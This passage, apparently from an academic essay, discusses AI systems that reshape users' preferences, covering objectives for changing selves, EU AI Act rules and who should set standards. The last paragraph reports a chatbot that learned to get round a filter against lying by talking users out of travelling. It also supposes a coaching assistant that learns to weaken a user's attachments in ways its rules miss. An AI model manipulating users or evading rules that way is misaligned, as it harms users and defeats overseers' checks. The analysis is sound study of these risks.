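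Roles have the advantage of carrying information that the weights leave out. Lowering f from 4 to 0 could cure a fear of spiders or end what Pruss values in a friendship. If the stakes and chances are also the same, a formula based only on those numbers must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob and Diana, and doubt that any single objective will give acceptable results wherever people's preferences can change. They take some comfort in the fact that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing selves.

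An enforceable rule would have to distinguish comforting someone after a loss from making losses matter less to her, which is hard to do. Franklin and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which would have banned subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways that cause physical or psychological harm. The developer of a machine that makes losing hurt less could argue that it prevents psychological harm. A rule against changing people's attachments without their consent would cover the case better, but enforcing it would require detecting the change, which is the purpose of the trial of prize draws.

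Standards can shift too. Carroll and colleagues note that their model could also describe a society whose shared preferences change. If millions of people grew used to machines that talked them out of their disappointments, they might come to see such persuasion as part of a coach's job. Developers would have commercial reasons to encourage that view, so they should not be the only ones who set the standards or check whether their systems meet them.

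Training can also teach a system to get around a rule. Williams and colleagues used a filter that kept their chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead. If developers forbid a coaching assistant to tell Judith that defeat doesn't matter, but keep training it on how she feels after defeats, it may learn to lower f in a way the rule doesn't cover.
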